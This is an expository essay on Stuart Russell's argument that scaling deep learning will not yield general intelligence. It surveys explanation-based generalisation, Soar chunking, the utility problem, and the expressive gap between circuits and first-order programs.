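# Deep learning, explanation-based generalisation and general intelligence

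## The argument and its terms

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that trains large networks of simple computing elements on examples. It produced the image recognisers and translation systems of the 2010s, and it underlies the language models in today's chatbots. Some AI researchers doubt that deep learning can lead to general intelligence by itself, roughly the ability to learn any task that people can do. The most prominent is Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the field's standard textbook.

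Russell gave his simplest illustration in the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020), a podcast conversation with the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker. He observed that a children's picture book has one picture of a giraffe, often a crude cartoon, rather than a million, and that the child recognises giraffes from then on. Deep networks of that time needed thousands, and sometimes millions, of examples to learn such a concept. Russell also recalled a Stanford class in the mid-1980s where someone asked the psychologist Gordon Bower how many examples people need to learn the kind of thing that machine-learning researchers were then teaching their programs. Bower answered that people usually need one, and sometimes two.

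The comparison is a little unfair because the network starts from nothing, while the child has already spent a few years looking at animals, toys and drawings. But this difference is close to Russell's point. The child uses prior knowledge to interpret the picture, and the dispute is over whether a deep network can do the same.

### How a deep network learns

A deep network consists of units in layers. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each number by a weight (the strength of that connection), adds up the results and passes on a number that depends on the sum. A picture goes in as a long list of pixel values, and a score for "giraffe", "elephant" and so on comes out. "Deep" only means that there are many layers. Russell's example in the conversation with Pinker was a network a thousand layers deep and 20,000 units wide. Most people would not have expected a network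 of 20 million units to be trainable.

Training changes a network's weights but not its wiring. This is why Russell calls a network a circuit, meaning a fixed arrangement of simple computing elements through which a signal passes once. In Russell's argument, the word refers to the whole network. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what happens inside trained networks, use it for a small part of a network that does one identifiable job, such as detecting curves in an image.

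The weights start out random. In supervised learning, as Russell explains to the writer Martin Ford in the interview *Stuart J. Russell*, the system receives a set of examples of a concept with a label for each. A formula called the loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the labels. Gradient descent then nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the loss with respect to that weight

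A toy network with a single weight w turns an input x into the output wx. If w starts at 1 and x is 2, the output is 2. If the right output is 6, the squared error is (2 − 6)² = 16. The slope of that error with respect to w is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16, which is negative, so raising w will lower the error. With a step size of 0.1, w moves from 1 to 2.6, the output rises to 5.2 and the error drops to 0.64. A real network does the same for millions or billions of weights at once, using a small random batch of examples at each step. Backpropagation computes all those slopes efficiently by working backwards from the output. MIT Technology Review traces its central place in AI to a 1986 paper by Geoffrey Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams.

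Generalisation means doing well on new cases. A network that did well only on its training examples would be of little use, so researchers hold back some examples and test the network on those. Generalisation can fail when a network learns the wrong feature. Russell complained to Pinker, for example, that many learning algorithms were recognising the background of a photograph and not the object in front of it, because the background happened to correlate with the label. The hypothesis space is the set of rules that a learner could in principle adopt. For a network, this is every rule that some setting of its weights would produce. Sample efficiency is how well a learner performs for a given number of examples.

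Language models are also deep networks, but they can learn a task in several ways, and the number of examples they need depends heavily on which way they learn it.

Pretraining is the first and longest stage. The network learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing, and nobody has to label the data because the text itself contains the right answer. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more carefully chosen body of material, or on rewards for good answers. Both stages change the network's weights, whereas prompting only gives the model text to respond to with the weights it already has. If the prompt contains a few worked examples of an unfamiliar task and the model picks up the task from them, researchers call this in-context learning. *Future of AI*, a chapter of the textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, describes this as retrieval more than learning.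 On that account, pretraining leaves millions of small text-processing programs in the network, and a prompt retrieves one of them.

Chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. The network runs once for each new word, and its input includes everything written so far. Such a model is a circuit run repeatedly with its own text as a notepad, so a limit on what a circuit can do in one pass does not automatically apply to it.

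### The premises

Put in order, the argument runs like this:

1. A deep network is a circuit, and circuits express general knowledge badly.
2. Partly for that reason, a deep network needs very many examples.
3. People often learn from one case, because they explain the case with what they already know.
4. The world does not hold enough examples of everything that a general intelligence must learn.

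Therefore, scaling up deep learning, with more data, larger networks and more computing power, will not be enough to produce general intelligence.

Russell illustrates the claim about circuits with Go, a game in which two players place stones on a board of 19 by 19 points and capture stones by surrounding them. A program can state the rule of capture once: for every point on the board, if there is a stone on it and the enemy surrounds it, the stone is dead. (Russell admits that this is only roughly how Go works.) Programming languages express "for every" with loops, and logic expresses it with the universal quantifier. A circuit, Russell told Pinker, cannot express it. It needs separate circuitry at each point, which makes 361 copies of the same rule, and training has to get each copy right separately. An example of capture in one corner would then teach the network nothing about the opposite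 corner, so the network would need more data because it cannot express the rule once for the whole board.

Convolutional networks, the standard design for images in the 2010s, partly solve this problem. They apply one small set of weights at every position in the picture, so whatever they learn in one place applies everywhere. Russell called this "a kind of cheating", because the designers built in the "for every" by hand. One could fairly answer that designers are free to do this. The networks behind language models also reuse their weights at every position in a text, and the figure of 361 separate copies applies only to a network with no such sharing. How much of the claim holds in theory depends on the expressive power of circuits and programs.

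The second reason deep learning needs so much data, and the more serious one in Russell's view in 2020, is that the network has no prior knowledge to apply to a new problem. If animals are described by ten yes-or-no features, such as whether the neck is long, there are 1,024 possible descriptions and 2 to the power of 1,024 ways of sorting them into giraffes and everything else. A single labelled giraffe rules out exactly half of these ways, but the number left is still more than 300 digits long. No learner can find the right rule among them from that evidence alone, so anyone who does learn from one picture must have ruled out nearly all the candidates beforehand.

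Russell described two kinds of knowledge that let a learner dismiss irrelevant details. One is general knowledge of the world, such as that it contains objects that stand out from a background. The other is knowledge about the thing to be predicted. A child who hears the word "giraffe" already knows what a kind of animal is, and so knows that the neck may matter and the animal's owner does not. To show what it is like to lack such knowledge, Russell imagined training a system to predict a property called P1279A. With enough examples, the system might predict P1279A perfectly, but the result would be useless because P1279A has no connection to the system's other knowledge.

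In that conversation Russell spoke of prior knowledge, and explanation is one way of using it. In the 1980s AI researchers formalised this as explanation-based generalisation. The learner uses existing knowledge to work out why an example has a certain property, then forms a general rule from only what was needed to explain it.

The claim that the world has too few examples rests on a thought experiment. Suppose a machine had to learn what to do next directly from the complete record of everything it had ever perceived, as one huge supervised learning problem. Russell thought the universe does not contain enough data for that. Pinker added that although people talk of an AI that will cure cancer, nobody can train it on 60 million other diseases and their cures.

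Both examples assume that a network must learn each new thing more or less from scratch, from examples of that thing. This is the weakest part of the argument, and Russell partly conceded it at the time. He said deep learning researchers would probably reply that a network which has perceived a great deal builds up internal features that make the next concept easier to learn, and he added, "There's probably some truth in that too." Pretraining applies this idea on a vast scale. If it lets a network learn each later task from few examples, developers need the enormous number of examples only once, and a shortage of solved cancers matters much less. If new tasks still require many examples after pretraining, or if the features help only with tasks that resemble the training data, the argument still mostly holds.

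The argument also depends heavily on what "general intelligence" means. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) defines general-purpose AI as systems "capable of quickly learning to perform at a high level" wherever people can perform well. The word "quickly" makes sample efficiency part of the definition. A machine that did every existing human job but needed a billion examples to learn each new one would not meet this definition, however much it changed the economy. Someone who defines general intelligence by what a system can already do could accept all four premises and still reject the conclusion.

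### How Russell has stated it since 2020

Russell has made the argument several times, with changing emphasis. In a 2020 interview with the Carnegie Council, Russell complained only that deep learning tends to require a huge amount of data. In the conversation with Pinker four months later, Russell added the points about circuits and missing knowledge, saying that deep learning systems do not really know things and cannot, for example, read a book and then use what they learned to design a radio telescope. Russell nevertheless expected progress to continue for perhaps another decade without any major new idea, and then to stall unless researchers brought back the rest of AI, such as logical reasoning and explicit knowledge.

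In the slides for his Berkeley lecture *The Future of AI*, Russell points to what might replace the circuit. He quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who wrote in 2017 that the promising directions were "models closer to general-purpose computer programs". Russell also lists the integration of learning with knowledge and the cumulative discovery of concepts and theories among the things still missing from AI.

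Russell gave the fullest written version of the argument in his 2022 essay, where he predicted that within about a decade AI would move away from systems that consist of one large trained network. The new systems would have separate parts with clear meanings, based on logic and probability, and deep learning would connect them to raw perception. Russell gave six reasons. Two are the argument's first premise, that circuits are limited in their power to express general knowledge, and the core of its third, that a learner needs prior knowledge to generalise reliably from a few examples. Another, which follows from these, is the great benefit of being able to improve a system by telling it something instead of collecting more data. A fourth is deep learning's poor performance, which includes its fragile generalisation as well as the amount of data it needs. The last two, which could be true even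 if deep networks learned as fast as children, are that engineers can analyse a system more rigorously when it reasons with explicit knowledge, and that deep learning's faults might cause flagship projects such as self-driving cars to fail.

Russell also addressed the objection that explicit knowledge has to come from people who type it in. He argued that a system can learn explicit representations from data, and offered science as the example, a body of clearly stated, modular knowledge that people ultimately learned from observation. He discussed scale only briefly. Language systems of the time already processed thousands of times more text in a few days than any person has ever read, but he still found their understanding brittle and often parrot-like.

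Language models improved a great deal after that, but Russell's view of scaling did not change. Two years later, in the talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell (2024) suggested that large language models may be a detour on the route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that making them bigger is not the answer. Russell mentioned in the same talk that Peter Norvig, the co-author of the textbook, disagrees and thinks researchers already have the basic template of AGI, much as the Wright brothers had that of an aeroplane.

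Russell's most recent statement is a February 2026 interview with Anirudh Suri (2026) about the limits of current methods, on *AI Futures*, a podcast made with India's technology ministry. According to the account in Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell* (2026), the central point is now the difference between circuits and programs. Russell argued that the field has done almost nothing but train circuits since about 2012, although programs can express far more, and that scale has hidden the difference. When enlarging language models began to bring smaller gains, attention moved to models that use more computation for reasoning, but Russell does not think that this will be enough either. Infinity Compliance's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of $3 trillion AI bubble*, a reposted news report, reports the same complaint and adds that Russell expects program-based methods to need much less data and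 energy.

Stellar Moments also reports a new version of the giraffe example, in which Russell said that current systems may need four or five billion examples to learn what a person learns from four or five. The number is best read as a figure of speech, since the task and system are unspecified, and it is unclear whether the billions belong to pretraining or to the task itself. Russell's example of AI that works well is the protein-structure program AlphaFold. Its designers built knowledge of physics and chemistry into the learning process, as Russell recommends, but AlphaFold is itself a deep network. It therefore supports adding knowledge to deep learning, but provides little evidence about whether circuits are the wrong material.

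The swing Russell predicted in 2022 had not come by the time of this interview. According to Stellar Moments, he was surprised that nearly everyone was still following the same strategy when so much money was at stake.

### Older complaints about neural networks

In the 1980s and 1990s, Pinker, the psychologist Gary Marcus and others argued that neural networks which only associate features with features could not properly handle even the past tense of verbs. Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, described deep learning, as people mostly used it, as a statistical technique for classifying patterns, and reviewed its weaknesses. Marcus (2020) called it data hungry, shallow, brittle and limited in its ability to generalise. In one example from the 2020 paper, a system correctly named John Elway as the quarterback in a passage about the Super Bowl, but answered "Jeff Dean"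 after researchers added an irrelevant sentence about a quarterback of that name.

Faults of this kind belong to particular systems, and better systems can remove them. Pinker complained in 2020 that a request for nearby fast food other than McDonald's returned a list of McDonald's restaurants, a mistake that current chatbots can avoid. Russell's argument shares the complaint about data but attributes the problem to the way networks represent what they learn and to the knowledge they cannot use. Fixing individual errors would therefore not refute the argument, but a network that reliably learned unfamiliar rules from a few examples would.

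## Explanation-based generalisation: from one example to a rule

In the early 1980s several AI researchers, working separately, wrote programs that could learn a general rule from a single example. Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli (1986), in *Explanation-Based Generalization*, described what these programs had in common. They contrasted the method with similarity-based learning, which compares many examples and looks for shared features. As with the giraffe, the examples alone cannot settle which rule is right. A similarity-based learner therefore needs a bias, a built-in preference for some rules over others, and it cannot justify the rule it learns. An explanation-based learner instead relies on knowledge of the subject, from which it can prove its rule.

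### The inputs and the steps

The method needs four inputs:

- The goal concept is a definition of what the learner has to recognise.
- The training example is one case that fits the goal concept.
- The domain theory is the general knowledge about the subject that the learner already has and can reason with, in the form of rules and facts.
- The operationality criterion lays down the terms in which the learner must state its new rule.

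The learner is given a definition of the concept it is supposed to learn, but a definition can be correct and still be hard to apply. Another of Mitchell and colleagues' examples defines a cup as an open vessel that is stable and that people can lift. A camera cannot detect "liftable" directly, but it can detect a handle, so a vision program needs a rule about handles, flat bottoms and hollows that point upwards. The operationality criterion requires such a rule. Without this criterion, the original definition would already be a correct answer, and there would be nothing to learn.

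The learner first explains the example by proving from the domain theory that the example fits the goal concept. It then generalises by finding the conditions under which the same proof would hold for other cases.

### One box on one end table

Mitchell and colleagues' main example is learning when it is safe to stack one object on another. By definition, stacking x on y is safe if y is not fragile or if x is lighter than y. The training example is a red box, OBJ1, on a blue end table, OBJ2. The box has a volume of 1 and a density of 0.1, in unspecified units, and a diagram in the paper also gives the objects' owners. The part of the domain theory that matters here is short:

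- An object's weight is its volume times its density.
- One object is lighter than another if its weight is less.
- An end table weighs 5, by default.
- 0.1 is less than 5.

The new rule may use only the terms that describe examples, such as volume and colour, and a few others that are easy to check, such as "less than", so it cannot use "lighter" or "fragile".

The learner begins by proving that this particular stack is safe. The box weighs 1 × 0.1 = 0.1. OBJ2 is an end table, so it weighs 5. The box is lighter than the table, so the stack is safe. From the example, the proof uses only the box's volume, its density, and the fact that the object underneath is an end table. The learner discards the colours, the owners and the fact that OBJ1 is a box, because the proof doesn't use them.

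What remains still describes only one object on one table. The learner has to find out how much each detail could change before the proof failed, and it does so by regression. It starts from the goal in general form, with x and y in place of the two objects, and goes back through the rules that the proof used. At each rule it works out what would be enough for the conclusion to hold:

- It is safe to stack x on y if x is lighter than y.
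- x is lighter than y if x weighs w₁, y weighs w₂, and w₁ < w₂.
- All of that holds if x has volume v and density d, y is an end table, and v × d < 5.

The conditions in the last line are the learned rule. An object with a volume of 8 and a density of 0.5 weighs 4, so the rule covers it, whatever its shape or colour. If its density were 1, it would weigh 8 and the rule would not apply.

| Detail | Did the proof use it? | What happens to it in the rule |
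|---|---|---|
| The objects OBJ1 and OBJ2 | Yes | Become the variables x and y |
| Volume of 1 | Yes | Becomes the variable v |
| Density of 0.1 | Yes | Becomes the variable d |
| Box's weight of 0.1 | Yes | Becomes the product v × d |
| OBJ2 is an end table | Yes | Stays |
| Table's weight of 5 | Yes | Stays |
| OBJ1 is a box; colours; owners | No | Drop out |

The volume and density become variables because the rule for weight works with any numbers. "End table" and 5 have to stay because the theory gives a default weight only for end tables.

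Some earlier work assumed that a learner could skip regression and replace the constants in the proof with variables. The stacking example shows how this can go wrong. The number 0.1 appears in the proof as the box's density and also, because the volume is 1, as its weight. Replacing 0.1 with the same variable throughout would produce the condition that the *density* of x is less than 5. The learner would then approve a block with a volume of 100 and a density of 1, which weighs 100.

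A similarity-based learner would have trouble finding the condition v × d < 5. Such learners usually test simple features before complicated ones, and a box and a table have a vast number of simpler features and relations, such as whether their owners are of the same sex. The explanation-based learner does not test any of these, because it takes the condition directly from the proof.

The rule is narrower than the definition it came from. A heavy crate on a steel bench is safe under the definition because the bench is not fragile, but the rule does not cover it, because the example was safe for a different reason and the proof used only that reason. The method therefore produces conditions sufficient for the goal concept, but they may not be necessary. A learner would need more examples to cover the other ways a stack can be safe.

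### How closely to follow the example

DeJong and Mooney (1986) replied in the next issue of the same journal with *Explanation-Based Learning*. They accepted the basic idea but thought that the method stuck too closely to its example. The stacking rule calculates the upper object's weight from its volume and density only because the first proof did. Suppose the domain theory also includes a default weight of 1 for ashtrays, and the upper object is an ashtray of unknown density. The learner can easily use the domain theory to prove that the ashtray is lighter than the table, but the learned rule does not cover this case.

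Longer examples make this worse. One of DeJong and Mooney's programs read a story in which John forces Mary into his car at gunpoint, locks her in a hotel room and telephones her rich father, Fred, who pays $250,000 at a restaurant for her release. Mary's blue jeans drop out because they explain nothing, but the telephone call remains because the plan works only if Fred hears about the bargain. A learner that kept every step of the proof would learn a rule that a kidnapping requires a telephone, a millionaire's daughter and a payment at a restaurant.

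DeJong and Mooney addressed this problem with schemas, which are packages of knowledge about the usual ways to reach a goal, such as capturing someone or striking a bargain. When part of an explanation is an ordinary instance of a known schema, the learner keeps the schema and drops the details. It also replaces each action with the most abstract one that still supports the explanation. Telephoning becomes communicating, and the father becomes someone who cares about the victim. The resulting concept covers a ransom note or a telegram, although the story contained neither.

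They also thought that the operationality criterion should not be a fixed list of terms. It is easy to tell whether "2 + 2 = 4" is provable, for example, but in 1986 nobody could tell whether Fermat's last theorem was. In their version, a goal counts as operational once the system has a schema for reaching it, so the list grows as the system learns.

They also point out that a learner can construct its explanation alone or build it by watching someone else solve the problem, as a person does with a worked example. Alone, a system given the relevant physics and the goal of turning electricity into light would have to repeat something like Edison's search for the light bulb. The hint "try tungsten" would shorten the search a great deal, and watching an expert make a bulb would shorten it further. A single example can therefore contribute much more than a label, because it may contain most of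 a solution that the learner would not have found.

DeJong and Mooney also found that regression finds the right conditions but can attach them to a goal that is too general. In their example, the proof shows that a man will kill himself, but the resulting goal is still "x kills y" for any two people. One repair is to run the proof again from the general conditions. DeJong and Mooney preferred to keep two lists of substitutions while building the proof, one with the example's values and the other with only the matches that the rules require. Applying the second list to the finished proof gives the general rule directly. Mooney and Bennett (1986) tested this technique on examples from several domains.

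### Chunking and partial evaluation

Soar, an architecture for a system that its designers hoped would be capable of general intelligence, uses a similar method. *Chunking in Soar* (Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell, 1985) describes how Soar learns rules from its own experience of pursuing goals. When Soar solves a subgoal, it works out the general conditions under which the solution would be valid again and stores them with the result as a new rule, called a chunk. When those conditions next hold, Soar uses the chunk instead of solving the subgoal again. *Mapping Explanation-Based Generalization onto Soar* (Rosenbloom and Laird, 1986) calls chunking "similar to but not the same as" explanation-based generalisation. One practical difference is that Soar sets its own learning tasks as it works, whereas the method of Mitchell and colleagues leaves open where the goal concept and the other inputs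 come from.

The method also closely resembles partial evaluation, a technique from outside AI that speeds up a program when some of its inputs are known in advance, by carrying out beforehand every step that depends only on those inputs. For instance, a program that raises x to the power n becomes x × x × x if n is always 3. By 1988 researchers had shown that explanation-based learning, when its explanations are proofs, is equivalent to partial evaluation of logic programs, as Zito-Wolf (1991) pointed out in a review of Steven Minton's book *Learning Search Control Knowledge*. In the stacking case, the learner has already expanded the definition of "safe to stack" and looked up the weight of an end table, so it doesn't have to repeat those steps when it uses the rule.

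Mitchell and colleagues granted that in principle the learner needs no example, since it could expand the goal concept in every possible way without one. But a program that did this for cups would in effect be designing every possible cup, and a vision system would never meet most of them. An example directs the work to cases that actually occur. Etzioni (1990), in *Why PRODIGY/EBL Works*, predicted that even without examples, STATIC, a program that transforms a problem solver's rules in advance, could match an explanation-based learner in some cases.

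### Other ways to learn from few examples

Many systems can do something useful after one example or a handful, and most of them do not use explanation.

Induction goes from particular cases to a rule that does not logically follow from them. Dietterich (1986), in *Learning at the Knowledge Level*, discusses a program called AQ11 that inferred rules for diagnosing 15 soybean diseases from 290 diseased plants. In an artificial example he gives, a small red square and a big black circle are pretty, but a small black circle is not. AQ11 might produce the rule that everything big or red is pretty. "Everything big or square" fits equally well, and AQ11 has no information about prettiness that favours either rule, so it selects by form, preferring general rules with few alternatives.

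Analogy transfers an explanation from one case to another. Patrick Winston's program ANALOGY, which Mitchell and colleagues used for comparison, learned about cups from a library of annotated objects. One note recorded that a brick was stable because it had a flat bottom, and another that a suitcase was liftable because it had a handle. ANALOGY could build a plausible explanation of why a new object was a cup from these notes. But it had no general rule about handles, so it could not prove that what held for a suitcase would hold for a cup. It generalised anyway, in effect treating each such link as a general law.

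Nearest-neighbour matching stores examples and gives a new case the label of the most similar one. The result depends on how similarity is measured. If colour, owner and shape count as much as density, a red box made of a very dense metal will seem almost identical to the original box, and the method will label the stack safe even though it would break the table.

One-shot recognition means identifying a new kind of thing after seeing one example, as the child does with the giraffe. A system with good features for animals can do this by storing a description of the first giraffe and comparing later animals with it. It does not need to explain why the long neck matters and the colour of the page does not. The child, too, may be using prior knowledge without deriving anything from it.

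Correct answers are often not enough to tell these methods apart. Suppose two learners see the red box on the end table. One uses the domain theory to derive the rule about weight, while the other has no theory and goes by resemblance. Both then correctly answer that an orange box with a volume of 2 and a density of 0.1 is safe. A red box with a volume of 1 and a density of 8 would separate them, because it closely resembles the original but weighs more than the table.

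A learner that has already seen thousands of objects on end tables, and has learned by induction that heavy ones cause damage, is harder to distinguish from one that reasons from the theory. It would also get the dense box right, without deriving anything from the single example. After pretraining, a language model may be in the same position on most everyday subjects. To tell it apart from the learner with the theory, one would have to state something absent from its past experience, for instance that the end tables in the next room are toys and weigh 0.05. A learner that reasons from the theory would then reject a box weighing 0.1 in that room, while one that could only repeat its past experience would accept it.

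### Whether the learner gains any knowledge

The rule about stacking follows from the definition and the domain theory, so in one sense the learner knew it before seeing the box. Dietterich made this objection precise using the computer scientist Allen Newell's idea of the knowledge level. A description at this level covers a system's knowledge and goals but not how it works. It also treats the system as knowing everything that follows logically from what it knows, however long the proof.

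Dietterich applied this to LEX2, an explanation-based program that learned which operations were useful for solving integrals. Before learning, LEX2 could solve any integral its operations allowed if it had unlimited time to try them in every order. After learning, it solved the same integrals faster. Dietterich called this symbol-level learning because performance improved with no change at the knowledge level.

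Mitchell and colleagues had accepted the premise of this objection but thought it misleading. In chess, they noted, the best move in every position follows from the rules, yet someone who has just heard the rules plays badly and has years of learning ahead. Dietterich agreed that it was "very unsatisfying" to say that a grandmaster gains no knowledge. He suggested treating the grandmaster as two systems. One contains the rules and could in principle search through every game. The other is a store of patterns for recognising good and bad positions, and it does gain knowledge as the grandmaster studies.

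The reason for moving the boundary in this way is sound. No real reasoner has unlimited time, and a conclusion that would take a million years to reach is of no use until someone has reached it. For practical purposes, then, a method that makes the hidden consequences of existing knowledge available is a method of learning.

The objection matters more when we ask where the domain theory comes from. Explanation-based generalisation shows how learning from one case, as in Russell's argument, could work, but only for a learner that already has a suitable theory. It does not explain how anyone acquires one. In Dietterich's analysis, a deductive system can still gain knowledge when it receives new facts from outside. For example, a program that has the rule that all men are mortal can deduce that Homer is mortal once someone tells it that Homer is a man. But someone has to supply the facts, or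 the system has to get its general rules by induction, which may take a great many examples.

### Theories that are incomplete, too slow or wrong

The stacking theory is tiny and contains everything the proof needs. Mitchell and colleagues admitted that such a theory is unrealistic for most real tasks. No theory of economics can prove why a particular share doubled in a year. But even an incomplete theory can suggest that the company's cash reserves may be relevant and that the president's middle initial probably is not. A learner could still use it to shorten the list of candidate features, then compare examples in the ordinary way. Michael Lebowitz's program UNIMEM worked in the opposite order. It searched congressional voting records for patterns, such as midwestern members voting for farm subsidies, and then tried to explain each pattern to prune and refine what it had found.

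In other subjects the theory is complete but too slow to use. The rules of chess determine whether an opening move is sound, but nobody can carry out the proof. Nor would anyone use quantum physics to decide whether a table will hold a box. People instead use rougher theories, such as that a king surrounded by friendly pieces is in no danger, which are quick to apply but sometimes false. In 1986 Mitchell and colleagues considered it an open problem how a program could form such approximations and determine when they are reliable.

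A theory can also contradict itself, and the stacking theory does so when the learner knows a table's volume and density. If these give a weight of 2, the theory assigns the table two weights, 2 and the default of 5. The learned rule would allow a box weighing 4 to be stacked on the table, even though the box is heavier.

Errors in the theory are especially dangerous for this method because it needs so little evidence. A proof guarantees only that the rule follows from the theory, so a learner with a false theory can prove and adopt a false rule after one example. A learner that compares hundreds of cases has some chance of finding one that contradicts the rule.

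DeJong and Mooney suggested using failures to repair a learned concept. A cup with a suitcase handle over the top, like a small pail, meets ANALOGY's requirements, but it is difficult to drink from because the hand is in the way. A learner that had kept its proof could trace this failure to the handle's position, and the handle to the requirement that the cup be liftable. It could then identify which part of its concept to change, whereas a learner without an explanation could detect only that something had gone wrong. DeJong and Mooney knew of no program that did this at the time.

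Zito-Wolf thought the problem was treating an explanation as a proof. Human problem solvers also use rough expectations about the results of actions and knowledge of categories picked up from experience, both of which a strict proof excludes. He wanted to connect explanation with induction, and cited work by Michael Pazzani in which a program learned by induction the knowledge it later used for explanation. If that works in general, pretraining could give a network the theory it later uses to learn by explanation.

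### When remembering costs more than working it out

To use a stored rule at the right moment, a learner must repeatedly check whether it applies. *Acquiring effective search control rules* (Minton, Carbonell and colleagues, 1987) states that a rule is worth keeping only if, over time, it saves more time than these checks take. If a check takes two milliseconds and the rule saves 100 milliseconds once in every 100 checks, the average saving is one millisecond per check, and the system would be faster without the rule. This became known as the utility problem.

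Minton measured the effect in PRODIGY, a problem-solving program that learned rules for choosing its next step. It derived these rules by explaining its successes, its failures and the cases where reaching one goal undid another. According to Zito-Wolf's review, Minton used several hundred problems from three domains, which were stacking blocks, moving a robot between rooms and scheduling jobs in a workshop. PRODIGY simplified each new rule, estimated how much time it would save and how much it would add, and discarded rules that gave no net saving. It typically kept about 20 per cent of them. With these rules, PRODIGY solved problems two to three times as fast, close to the improvement from hand-written rules. Both simplifying and discarding rules were critical to this result.

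The improvement is real but modest. The search for a solution grows exponentially with the solution's length, so a rule that removes bad choices at every step should ideally help more as problems get harder. Zito-Wolf found no clear sign of this in Minton's results, which came from three simple artificial worlds. The success may also depend on the kind of problem. Etzioni found that PRODIGY relied on non-recursive explanations, in which no step contains another step of the same kind. An explanation of how to clear a tower by removing the top block and then clearing the rest is recursive and hard to turn into a compact rule.

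A single rule that is too general can take far more computation to match than the search it was learned from. Kim and Rosenbloom (1993) describe a task in which the system has to find a path between two points on a grid. With good guidance, the original search takes time proportional to the length of the path. The rule learned from that search may leave out the guidance, so matching the rule means trying every path of that length. For a path of ten steps with three choices at each, the guided search takes ten steps, but the rule may have to try 59,049 paths.

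One response is to limit what a rule can express, as Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom (1990) did with Soar in *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness*. This limits the computation needed to match each rule, but the system can no longer state some useful rules compactly. Kim and Rosenbloom's *Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules* notes that other remedies, including Minton's, cannot guarantee that using a rule will take no more computation than solving the original problem did.

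Large numbers of rules that were each quick to match turned out to be easier to handle. In *Matching 100,000 Learned Rules*, Doorenbos (1993) found that the standard matching algorithms slowed down as rules accumulated, partly because each change in the system's working memory affected more of them. An improved algorithm let two systems learn over 100,000 rules without a significant loss of speed. In *Combining Left and Right Unlinking*, Doorenbos (1994) reported a further improvement that raised this to five out of seven test systems. At least in these systems, the number of rules was mostly an engineering problem. A single badly formed rule that was slow to match was a deeper problem, because the slowness came from what the rule expressed. A network that stored its conclusions in its weights would avoid the computation spent on matching rules, since each pass takes the same amount of computation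 however much the network has learned, though it might have other difficulties.

### A test for any system

The method's definition suggests a test that does not depend on how a system works inside. The tester states a short theory, gives one example with both relevant and irrelevant features, and then presents new cases that vary the two kinds of feature separately. The theory should use invented objects and properties, so that the system cannot already know the answers, and it should imply a yes or no answer for every case. For example, the learned stacking rule alone can show that a stack is safe, but not that it is unsafe. If the theory also includes the rule that every table is fragile, the definition of a safe stack implies that any object not lighter than its table is unsafe.

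Stacking shows what the test cases would look like, though it is too familiar for a real test. The example is again the red box, with volume 1 and density 0.1, on an end table that weighs 5.

| New case | Weight | Answer from the theory | Likely answer from resemblance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green barrel, different owner, volume 2, density 0.2 | 0.4 | Safe | Doubtful |
| Red box, same owner, volume 1, density 8 | 8 | Not safe | Safe |
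| Red box, same owner, volume 20, density 0.2 | 4 | Safe | Doubtful |
| Copy of the original box, on a toy end table that weighs 0.05 | 0.1 | Not safe | Safe |

The barrel differs from the first box in irrelevant features, so the answer should stay the same. The dense box differs in one relevant feature, which should reverse the answer. The large box tests whether the system has combined volume and density correctly, because a system that had only noticed that the first box was small would probably reject it. The toy table tests whether the system uses the weight that the theory gives. A system that guessed on ten yes-or-no cases would get them all right about once in a thousand attempts.

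The tester should repeat the test with a different theory, for example one in which matching colours make a stack safe and weight has no effect. The example and the new cases stay the same, but the relevant and irrelevant features are swapped. A system that relies on a general belief that heavy things break tables would do well on the first version and badly on the second. In both versions, the tester should also check that the system has understood the theory, since a misreading would look like a failure to generalise.

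A system could still pass by reasoning from the theory afresh in every case, without forming a rule from the example. To check for this, the tester can leave the example out. If the system does as well and works as quickly without the example, it learned nothing from it. The tester can also let the system study the example, then remove the theory before presenting the new cases. A system that formed and kept the rule will still answer correctly where the rule applies.

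## Circuits and programs as languages for knowledge

The stacking rule holds for any x and any y, which is why one red box was enough to learn it. Russell's first premise is that a circuit has nothing like x and y, so it has to hold general knowledge as a heap of separate cases. People who make this claim may mean any of three things:

- Programs can compute things that circuits cannot.
- Circuits can compute the same things, but only if they are much larger than the program.
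- A circuit of reasonable size exists, but training does not find it.

Stellar Moments quotes Russell's remark in the 2026 interview that programs are "massively more expressive and capable than circuits". The remark fits all three claims, but each claim needs different evidence, and one can be true while the others are false.

### One line or 47 million

First-order logic is a formal language for describing objects and the relations between them, using variables and the phrase "for every". Propositional logic lacks both and has only complete statements, such as "there is a black stone on point 57", which are true or false and can be combined with "and", "or" and "not". A Boolean circuit is propositional because each wire carries the truth value of one such statement. Russell told Pinker on the Future of Life Institute podcast that some circuit languages lack "things" as basic elements, while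 first-order logic and programming languages have them.

In Go, neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures a group as a whole. Part of the meaning of "group" is a rule about three points:

for every a, b and c, if a is connected to b and b is connected to c, then a is connected to c

Propositional logic needs a separate statement for each choice of three points, which makes 361 × 361 × 361 = 47,045,881 statements on a board of 361 points. Beginners often play on a board of 81 points, where the rule expands into 531,441 statements. A player who learns the one-line rule on the small board can use it on the large one, but a player who had memorised the 531,441 statements would still have more than 46 million to learn.

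Russell (2015) made the same comparison for chess in *Unifying Logic and Probability*. The rules take one page in first-order logic, 100,000 pages in propositional logic and 10^38 pages in the language of finite automata, which lists the game's states one by one. First-order logic needs only one formula for "piece p of colour c is on square x, y at move t". Propositional logic needs a separate statement for each combination of piece type, colour and square, or 6 × 2 × 64 = 768 statements for every move of the game, not counting the rules for how the pieces move.

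Even so, 100,000 pages at 3,000 characters a page is only 300 million characters, which would fit on a memory stick. Russell is concerned with learning rather than storage, and he calls first-order models "concise—and hence learnable". This is plausible, because there are far fewer possible one-page rulebooks than 100,000-page ones, so a learner has fewer wrong ones to rule out. But it assumes that the learner searches among short rulebooks, whereas training a network only adjusts its weights.

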